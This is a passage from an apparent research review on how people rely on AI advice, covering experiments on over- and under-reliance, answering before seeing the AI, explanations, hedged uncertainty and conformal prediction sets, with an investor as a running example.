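More dramatic results come from questions with fixed answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and they could always decline to answer. Some of them could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which Marcoccia and colleagues chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time. (It put Monica in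 a Fiat 500. She drives a Toyota Aygo.)

The main outcome was suspension of judgement, the share of questions on which a person wrote "I don't know", left the answer blank or typed something meaningless. In the last three experiments, half the participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
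|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes with each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always on screen | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

*Share of questions on which participants suspended judgement.*

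When no money was at stake, people with access to AI answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So people used the AI's wrong answers both on questions they would have left blank and on some they would have got right alone. In the second experiment, participants' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat in the third experiment. People consulted the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on suspension, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. AI sharply reduced suspension whether or not money was at stake.

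With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake but no AI got 27% of questions right, declined 39% and got 34% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 0.7 cents per question. People who saw the AI's answers got 14% right and 79% wrong, and lost about 6.5 cents per question.

The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that people stop saying "I don't know" once a plausible answer is in front of them. The researchers argue that this collapse in suspension can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but that again grades the decision by its outcome. The participants didn't know that the questions had been picked because the AI would fail them, and someone who expects a chatbot to know more about films than they do has good reason to give its answer. Three better-known models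 that the researchers checked were often right on every question except the one about Monica's vehicle. The experiments therefore don't show that people would be wrong to rely on an ordinary chatbot in this way, and Marcoccia and colleagues themselves say that nobody has tested whether suspension falls as far when the AI is usually right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides stronger evidence of over-reliance, because its participants could have checked the advice. They were given seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, which anyone can confirm by adding the two prices, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden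 instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short rationale.

In the first study, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

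In the second study, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they told correct advice from faulty advice. Incentives and feedback had more effect in the third study, where some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20% for people without incentives or feedback, and also followed slightly more of the correct ones. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, whereas 64% of them solved a puzzle without the chatbot.

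This improvement may not carry over well to unpredictable outcomes. A motivated person can discover that the ten-cent answer is wrong by doing a sum, and feedback then confirms the error, but our investor cannot check a forecast of next week's price this way.

### Real forecasts and investments

Results are less alarming in studies of real predictions and investments. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language-model assistant throughout. One assistant gave advice in the style of expert forecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (the frequencies of similar events in the past). A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Participants with either of the other assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group.

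Schoenegger and colleagues found that even an overconfident assistant improved people's forecasts, though it might have done harm if people had accepted bad advice uncritically. When they left out one unusual question, it improved accuracy by 29%, compared with 41% for the better assistant. People may have discounted its worst suggestions, or even its poor forecasts may have been better than their own. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A comparison with a weaker assistant is also not evidence of complementarity, which would also require the person and the assistant together to beat the assistant alone.

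Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured reliance more directly. In the spring of 2024, they asked 400 employees in South Korea who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their own. Both portfolios were based on the same table of information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was fairly aggressive and GPT-4o's was more cautious. Because of the random assignment, Choi and colleagues could measure how much the portfolios influenced people, and found that about 37% of the difference between the two ended up in people's final choices.

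Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's portfolio, on average about halfway. A written rationale made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took, but whether the AI's portfolio was aggressive or cautious made no detectable difference to their expected return relative to that risk.

The 37% can be read much like an average weight of advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move about a third of the way towards another person's opinion, so the result is close to the usual one for human advisers. It doesn't show whether people relied too much or too little on the AI, because there was no single best portfolio, and a cautious person who saw the aggressive advice had good reason to move only part of the way. But it does show that fluent AI advice about an uncertain future doesn't automatically replace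 people's own judgement.

People's reliance on advice also depends on who delivers it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Management Science* in January 2026, reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. According to HEC Paris, where two of the four researchers work, 137 of the bank's customers made investment decisions about personal loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker acted as gatekeeper for the AI's recommendations than when the AI advised them alone. The banker's involvement did not necessarily make the advice worse, so the AI-only group's lower reliance need not reflect worse advice. Choi and colleagues point out that the bank's system was built for this one task and that the decisions were yes-or-no, so the results don't carry over directly to someone asking a general chatbot about a pension.

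In an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, participants chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Nobody could know how the index would perform, but anyone could use arithmetic to work out which provider was cheaper. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that biased AI recommendations could steer people away from the best option, even those who would otherwise have decided well. The finding concerns over-reliance on AI in a financial choice that people could have checked themselves.

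### Why the results differ

One difference between the studies is that participants in the number-machine study decided whether to use the model's next prediction before seeing it, while those in the film experiments had a specific answer on the screen. People may find it easier to reject an algorithm in general than to reject a particular answer. Shaw and Nave's data fit this explanation: people left the chatbot unopened on nearly half of the puzzles but followed most of what it told them once they had opened it. However, people who open a chatbot may be the ones who are stuck. The fourth film experiment addressed that problem by showing everyone the AI's answer, and suspension was about as low as when people had to ask for it.

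The pension experiment complicates this explanation, because its participants also received a specific recommendation but did not adopt most of it. However, they had already built their own portfolios, while many people in the film experiments had no answer of their own. An AI's answer probably has more influence on someone who has nothing to compare it with.

The results may also differ because people in the number-machine study had watched the model miss repeatedly, while people in the film experiments never learned that the AI was wrong. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that aversion disappears as the AI's displayed error gets smaller. In Shaw and Nave's study, people rejected more faulty answers when given feedback and incentives together, but the effect of feedback alone is unknown. The average size of past errors does not fully explain how people react, because people in the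 number-machine study preferred the version of the model that was sometimes perfect even though both versions had the same average error.

The type of AI seems to explain less. Much of the evidence for under-reliance comes from studies of statistical formulas, and much of the evidence for over-reliance comes from studies of chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that chatbots' fluency may lower the threshold at which people feel ready to answer. But the pension advice also came from language models, and adding a paragraph of fluent reasoning had no measurable effect.

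Part of the conflict may come from how researchers set up their experiments. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that the weight people give an algorithm's prediction depends only weakly on how informative it is compared with their own. If our investor always moves halfway to the AI's prediction, she under-relies on an AI much more precise than she is and over-relies on one much less precise. Hardly anyone could beat the model in the number-machine study, so almost any refusal to use it counted as under-reliance, while the AI in the film experiments was almost always wrong, so using it almost always counted as over-reliance.

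The strongest evidence for over-reliance comes from questions with fixed answers, such as film details and puzzles. For unpredictable outcomes, the evidence comes mainly from the trip-planning study, whose results point the opposite way from Dietvorst and Bharti's. Marcoccia and colleagues expect their effect to appear in any domain where an AI readily gives a confident answer. That is plausible, but "I don't know" means something different when nobody can know. For our investor, the equivalent might be making no trade or giving a wide range of prices, and the film experiments don't show whether an AI forecast would make her less willing to do either.

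No study seems to have varied both the type of outcome and when people commit to using the advice, while keeping the adviser the same. Holstein and colleagues studied both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but used house prices that were already on record. An experiment could fill this gap by using one AI that is equally accurate on unpredictable outcomes, such as share prices, and on hard questions with fixed answers. Half the participants would decide whether to use its answer before seeing it, and the other half afterwards. If the timing of the decision explains the conflict, people would reject the AI in advance but accept its answers once they saw them, for both types of question. If unpredictability explains it, people would be reluctant to use the share forecasts even after seeing them.

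## What a first judgement and an explanation achieve

An AI's answer probably has the most influence on people who have no answer of their own, which is one reason to make them commit to one before they see the AI's. The argument for this two-stage process is roughly that the AI can't have influenced a judgement recorded beforehand, and that if the AI then disagrees, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the person thinks again and finds the mistake.

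All of this is plausible when the person is good at the task, but less so when she is predicting next week's share price, because her first judgement may be little better than a guess.

### When the first answer is close to a guess

Suppose the question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability $a$, the person is right with probability $h$, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

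$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-a)h}$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 90%, a disagreement lowers the AI's chance of being right to 31%, so the case is well worth a second look. But if the person is right only half the time, the formula gives $a$, and the AI's chance stays at 80% whether they disagree or not.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, ran an experiment that comes close to this case. They asked 50 novices whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer, revealed the AI's answer, and then asked again. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. The participants' first answers were right only 53% of the time, mainly because they called 59% of the images cancer when only 20% were. (They may have thought that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, in which case some of these "errors" were sensible caution.)

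Participants and the AI disagreed in exactly half of the 750 decisions. By the published counts, the AI was right 83% of the time when they agreed and 77% of the time when they disagreed, which is close to what the formula gives. Disagreement was therefore a very weak sign that the AI had made a mistake.

Thinking again didn't help participants much either. They switched to the AI's answer in 200 of the 375 disagreements, and they did so equally often when the AI was right and when it was wrong (53% in both cases), which suggests they weren't spotting its errors. Their accuracy rose to 67%, but they would have scored 80% by adopting all of the AI's answers.

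On two of the three images that the AI got wrong, most participants were right at first (86% and 74%), but they often gave up their correct answers.

When the AI agreed with them, people rarely changed their answers. They changed only 6 of the 375 answers that matched the AI's, although 64 of the 375 were wrong, and their confidence rose by about 14 points out of 100 when they kept a matching answer. Because people's first answers were so poor, a match was hardly any evidence that the AI was right. Cao and colleagues also tried several ways of displaying the AI's uncertainty, but none significantly reduced switching to wrong advice.

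### Sticking to one's own answer

The skin-cancer experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it can't show whether answering first helped or harmed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

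The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. This is anchoring on one's own first answer, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest some reasons for it: reopening a finished analysis takes effort, people dislike admitting to themselves that they were wrong, and earlier research links reversing a decision to more regret afterwards, even when the reversal improved the result. Regret seems especially relevant to our investor, since any forecast she switches to may fail through bad luck.

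Answering first also seems to have made radiologists think less about disagreements with the AI. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. Those who had answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. The two groups took about the same time overall.

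The two-stage process made people agree less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who answered first did better than the one-stage group when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) but worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the one-stage group and 94% for the AI alone. The differences are small, as was the study, but they don't suggest that answering first made people better at choosing which advice to follow.

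Relying less on AI across the board helps someone who follows too much of its advice but harms someone who follows too little. If the investor's AI forecasts better than she does and she can't tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, anchoring on her own guess will make her decisions worse.

The X-ray images, like the skin images, posed hard questions with fixed answers. There is less evidence from unpredictable outcomes, and it is not very encouraging. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen, who studied predictions about defendants and borrowers and found marginal gains from asking for people's own predictions first. An earlier experiment on algorithmic risk assessments, which Fogliato also led, found no difference in performance. (Buçinca and colleagues did find that forced first answers reduced reliance on wrong advice, in a comparison of several designs that add effort.)

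### Explanations work when people can check them

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way out, a person can't tell whether the AI is right without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

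Most explanations don't let a person check the AI's answer. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive may show how it reached its answer, but doesn't show that the answer is right. The AI may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and its answer may be right even if its reason is bad. Fok and Weld also think it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning, as long as it lets the person check the answer.

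Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, explanations produced no such gain beyond what the AI's recommendations and confidence scores achieved without them. All five successes involved mazes or questions with fixed answers, while one of the failures was a stock-price task with written rationales. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

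Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people must find checking worth the effort. They argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of checking an answer against those of simply accepting it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time.

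- A highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone was much harder than following the line.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them was laborious.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
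- Raising the bonus for a right answer from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced over-reliance.

In the last study, people also placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

These are good results for explanations, but the task was about as favourable as it could be. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so evidence of the error was always on the screen. An investor who examines a wrong forecast may find no evidence of the error.

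### What is there to check in a forecast?

A simple version of the cost-benefit account shows why this matters. Suppose a yes-or-no decision is worth $V$ if it turns out right, and checking costs $c$ in effort. The AI is right with probability $a$. Checking leads the person to reject a wrong answer with probability $d$ and a right answer with probability $f$. Compared with following the AI unchecked, she gains on average

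$$V\,[(1-a)\,d - a\,f] - c$$

If she catches every error and never rejects a right answer, then $d = 1$ and $f = 0$. If the AI is also right 80% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, then checking is worthwhile as long as she values the effort at no more than 10 cents. A clearer explanation lowers $c$, and a larger reward raises $V$, so both should make people check more often.

When nobody can foresee a forecast's errors, she is just as likely to reject a good forecast as a bad one, so $d$ equals $f$. If the AI does better than chance, checking then does the same harm as rejecting some of its forecasts at random. Making the explanation easier to read wouldn't help, and a larger bonus would only give her more reason to search for signs of error that don't exist.

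Most forecasts are less hopeless than this, because some of their errors come from a poor estimate rather than noise, and an explanation can expose a poor estimate. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, and the investor might notice that the "record orders" in the highlighted sentence belong to a competitor. But finding such a flaw doesn't verify the opposite forecast. The price may still rise, just as a maze may have a way out even if the AI's path goes through a wall.

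### The stock-trading experiment

In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's share-price predictions. Their 184 participants had little or no experience of trading. Each decided four times whether to buy or sell shares, using imaginary holdings of $100, and earned £0.50 for each decision that would have made money. They saw a price chart, five indicators (including volatility and the mood of economic news), and the AI's prediction of whether the price would be higher in seven days, with its confidence. The predictions were for weeks that had already passed, but participants didn't know how prices had moved.

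Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of three styles, named after types of logical reasoning:

- Inductive explanations listed the three most similar past days, with the price, the indicators and what the AI predicted for each.
- Abductive explanations coloured each indicator red or blue according to whether it pushed the prediction up or down, with stronger colours for larger effects.
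- Deductive explanations gave a rule, such as one indicator being above a threshold and another below, and showed how much less precise the rule would be without each part.

The effects depended on the AI's stated confidence, which was 12% to 55% in the "low" cases and 75% to 90% in the "high" ones.

| Explanation | Right decisions, low AI confidence | Right decisions, high AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
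| None | 52.4% | about 37% |
| Inductive | about 48% | 43.0% |
| Abductive | about 38% | 52.5% |
| Deductive | about 41% | 50.5% |

*Figures marked "about" follow from the published regression coefficients.*

Participants did better with abductive and deductive explanations when the AI's confidence was high, but did best without any explanation when it was low. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend that designers show explanations only when the AI is confident, and choose a style that suits the data. They advise against lists of similar cases for price charts, because comparing several sets of indicators takes as much work as analysing the original one.

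These results don't fully support the guidelines. The best result at high confidence, 52.5%, is practically the same as the result with no explanation at low confidence, and random guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on around 90 decisions, so the difference between 52.5% and 43.0% could easily be due to chance. There is stronger statistical evidence that the effect of these explanations changed with the AI's confidence than that one style is better than another.

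Participants given the better explanations also agreed more often with confident predictions that were right. Cau and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate trust, but how often participants agreed with wrong predictions matters just as much. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of that rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Participants could barely tell the two apart, if at all. At high confidence, people with deductive explanations agreed with 55% of the right predictions and about 54% of the wrong ones. With abductive explanations, the figures were 46% and about 41%.

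Another problem is that the AI was wrong in half of the cases selected for participants, at both levels of confidence, although it was right about 71% of the time in ordinary testing. Its stated confidence therefore did not help them predict whether it was right. The confidence score also did not cover all of the uncertainty, because the researchers calculated it from epistemic uncertainty alone. An AI could be 90% confident by this measure because it had data on many similar days, even if prices after such days were close to random.

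The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can change how novices respond to a confident forecast, but poor evidence that it helps them decide which forecasts to follow. It also can't show whether a designer should hide explanations when an AI's low confidence does mean that it is more likely to be wrong.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

The same team found a different pattern in two larger experiments, in which 659 people read handwritten digits and 665 judged the sentiment of reviews. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), inductive explanations, which list similar cases, were the most persuasive in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and the AI's uncertainty, and no one style appears to work everywhere. Inductive explanations may have persuaded people in the digit task but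 not in the trading task because a list of similar cases is easy to use when the cases are pictures of digits.

The difficulty of the task also matters, though the type of difficulty matters more than the amount. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to work out professions from short biographies, such as whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. They measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies but not on hard ones, and may have done harm on the hardest.

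This looks like the reverse of the maze result, in which explanations helped only when the task was hard, but the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does the work will find the exit. A hard biography is short and easy to read, but fits more than one profession. A share forecast is more like the biography, because the investor could spend all evening on it and still have two plausible answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of explanations only on cases where the AI was wrong, so their results don't show whether the highlights also made people less willing to follow good advice.

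*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loan and job applications. When the AI was right, people did better with explanations of the individual case than with summaries of the model's general rules, whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The advice to drop explanations at low confidence may therefore apply less widely, although the comparison had no group without an explanation. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, explanations of the individual case helped people who don't especially enjoy effortful thinking but misled people who do. That result comes from only 133 decisions and needs repeating, but it suggests that people who enjoy effortful thinking won't always use explanations well.

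*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and final judgements of 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more of these switches. There was no comparable effect on switches from wrong answers to right ones. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not people's trust in the AI or tendency to hold it responsible, so the evidence about those two causes is weaker.

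### Uses that don't depend on knowing the outcome

A first judgement can still be worth recording when nobody can know the outcome, because it preserves what the person knows before the AI's answer influences her. The formula for the best weight implies that even a poor numerical estimate improves the weighted average if its errors are independent of the AI's. An investor's first guess of "rise" or "fall" is less useful, because she can't average it with the AI's. If the AI is the better forecaster, her guess helps only if she can identify cases where she is more likely to be right.

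An explanation can help her identify those cases by showing what the AI took into account. If it shows that a forecast was based only on company results, for example, she has good reason to adjust the forecast for any takeover rumours she has read. If the forecast already included the rumours, adjusting for them would count them twice. She can check what was included without waiting for next week's price.

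The stock-trading experiment couldn't test this use of explanations, because its novices had little information beyond the charts and indicators that the AI also used. A better test would give participants relevant news in every case, include that news in the AI's input in only half of the cases, and measure whether explanations helped participants overrule the AI when its input lacked the news.

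## Telling people how uncertain the AI is

An explanation can show the investor what a forecast is based on, but not how often similar forecasts come true. The obvious way to tell her is to put a probability next to the forecast, such as "rise, 60%". She can then follow the AI when it is likely to be right and use her own view when it isn't.

This improves her decisions only under some assumptions:

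- The probability is calibrated for the case in front of her, and not just across all of the AI's forecasts.
- She understands what the probability means.
- She knows how good her own judgement is, so she has something to compare it with.
- She acts on the comparison, giving the AI more weight when it deserves more and less when it deserves less.

### Calibrated for whom?

In the example with 100 shares, the AI's forecasts had an 80% chance of being right for 60 of them, but only a 40% chance for the 40 with takeover rumours. If the AI can't tell the two groups apart, it will give every forecast a 64% chance of being right. It is then perfectly calibrated, because 64% of its forecasts come true. But for an investor who has read the rumours, 64% is too low for the first 60 shares and too high for the other 40.

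Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that if a person knows nothing the AI doesn't, a calibrated probability is all she needs, because she can compare it with the threshold her stakes imply. If she has information of her own, trusting that probability can lead her to a worse decision than trusting what she knows. This complicates the approach of telling people how uncertain the AI is, since extra knowledge is a common reason for keeping a person involved. Without such knowledge, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions.

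Many systems are not calibrated even on average. The raw scores of neural networks are often overconfident, and a correction based on past data can fail when conditions change. Experimenters can also spoil calibration through the cases they select, as in the stock-trading experiment.

### Percentages, pictures and words

| Form | What the investor might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Rise, 60%" | How large the rise might be |
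| Interval | "Between 92 and 118 pence (90% interval)" | Which prices in the range are likelier |
| Graphic | A coloured band that fades as the forecast gets less certain | The exact probabilities |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think it will rise" | How unsure the AI is |
| Prediction set | "Rise or little change (90% set)" | Which of the two is likelier |

Numbers are precise, but even experts misread them. Most people find words more natural, though words are vaguer.

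*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages with other kinds of support. In one study, 100 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Those without AI got 24.6% right, while those shown the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it. The group shown the AI's probability for every possible answer scored highest, but each group had only 20 people and the differences between kinds of support could easily be due to chance.

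On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, the probabilities didn't help. People who saw them got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% for people who also read an explanation by a language model. A reader can check a logical argument step by step, so this result fits the view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

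Cohen and colleagues also calculated afterwards how a mechanical rule would have scored on the visual puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI's top probability is much higher than its second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than people who saw the same probabilities. So the probabilities contained useful information that people failed to use. But neither study is a clean test of calibrated percentages, because the researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them. Both studies also used questions with fixed answers.

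Forecasts of Alzheimer's disease are closer to the investor's problem, since nobody may know for years whether they were right. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that shows a patient's predicted diagnoses over two years as coloured bands. It tested two ways of showing the AI's uncertainty, a yes-or-no marker and a gradual change in the strength of the colour, on 37 members of the public and 10 experts. The gradual version made the AI seem more reliable and helped people recognise its limits, while the yes-or-no marker made people more confident in the moment. These findings are mainly about attitudes. Making an AI seem more reliable improves decisions only if people were underrating it, and the study doesn't establish that they were.

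### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express doubt in ordinary words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions each. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For some, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

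First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and get more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that people did better because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. They didn't want to assume that language models hedge at the right moments, and research at the time suggested that they didn't. The design helps explain the benefit. The AI was no better than a coin toss on these questions, so people had little to lose by ignoring it, and a hedge gave them a reason to click on its sources or look elsewhere.

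Our investor can't look up next Friday's price. If the AI forecasts better than she does, a statement of uncertainty that discourages her from following its advice will make her decisions worse.

A hedge might be more useful if it came with a reason. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining the sources of an AI's uncertainty when it checks facts. An AI making a forecast could similarly tell an investor that "two of the company's main customers report opposite trends", which gives the investor more to look into than "I'm not sure". But while resolving a conflict between sources may well give a fact-checker the answer, it would remove only the epistemic part of the investor's uncertainty, the part that comes from missing information.

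### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers, built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose the AI gives each share a probability of a rise, a fall and little change. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect past forecasts for shares that the AI did not see in training, along with what happened. Suppose there are 99.
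2. Give each one a score for how surprising the outcome was, which is one minus the probability that the AI gave it. If the AI gave a rise 70% and the price rose, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new share, list every outcome that would score no more than the threshold. Here, that means every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

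If the AI gives a new share a 70% chance of rising, a 22% chance of little change and an 8% chance of falling, the set is "rise or little change". In general, with $n$ past cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the set for a case $x$ is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - \hat{p}_y(x) \le \hat{\lambda}\,\}$$

where $\hat{p}_y(x)$ is the AI's probability for outcome $y$, and $\hat{\lambda}$ is the past score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

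This works because, if the new share is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. That chance is still 90% if the AI's probabilities are poor, but the sets get longer.

Noise also makes the sets longer. Suppose the only outcomes are a rise and a fall, and the market is so noisy that the AI can do no better than giving one direction 60% and the other 40%. About 59 of the 99 past scores will be 0.4 and the other 40 will be 0.6. The 90th score is therefore 0.6, so every set contains both "rise" and "fall". These sets are always correct but give the investor no information, whereas a plain "60%" would show which direction is more likely.

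*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which applies the method to Parkinsonian disorders, measures how much a set narrows down three possible diagnoses:

$$\text{information gain} = \log_2 \frac{3}{\text{number of diagnoses in the set}}$$

A set with one diagnosis scores 1.58 bits, a set with two scores 0.58, and a set with all three scores zero. In practice, sets can come close to including every option. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reports sets that contained an average of 6.2 of 8 possible skin conditions and 4.4 of 5 grades of diabetic eye disease, though it used these sets mainly to choose medical actions, not to show to doctors. Requiring a rate above 90% makes sets even longer.

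### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over many sets, so it may not hold for the set on the screen. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested methods on a standard collection of tissue images. One method's sets contained the right answer 91% of the time overall. For the images on which the AI was least reliable, the sets were longer but contained the right answer only about 75% of the time. Those are the images a doctor is most likely to want help with.

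*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D by saying that the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. If specialists make this mistake, investors probably will too.

How closely the true rate matches the promised one also depends on how many past cases were used to set the threshold. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the theory can give a false sense of safety, because its guarantee is an average over all possible samples. With a single sample of 99 cases, the true rate behind a "90%" label will typically be off by about three percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the new share is like the old ones, which may no longer be true if interest rates jump.

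### What people do with prediction sets

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so people have to decide for themselves how to use it. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who form a judgement and then check that it is in the set, and others who consider only the options in the set. A very cautious person might choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set contained both "rise" and "fall", that person would probably not trade.

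*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects shown for 0.22 seconds, labelled the emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the AI's top three answers every time, and some saw prediction sets that varied in length. The researchers matched the top-three lists and the prediction sets to contain the right answer about equally often.

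People did better with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with sets and 55.4% with lists, but the AI's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time. The AI alone also did better than people with sets at classifying names. The object task was the only one where people with sets beat both the AI alone and unaided people.

The advantage came mostly from sets with a single answer, which in effect showed people that the AI was sure. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49), accuracy fell to 56.9%. Short sets are common when an AI recognises objects, but an AI forecasting share prices would rarely produce one if its sets had to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

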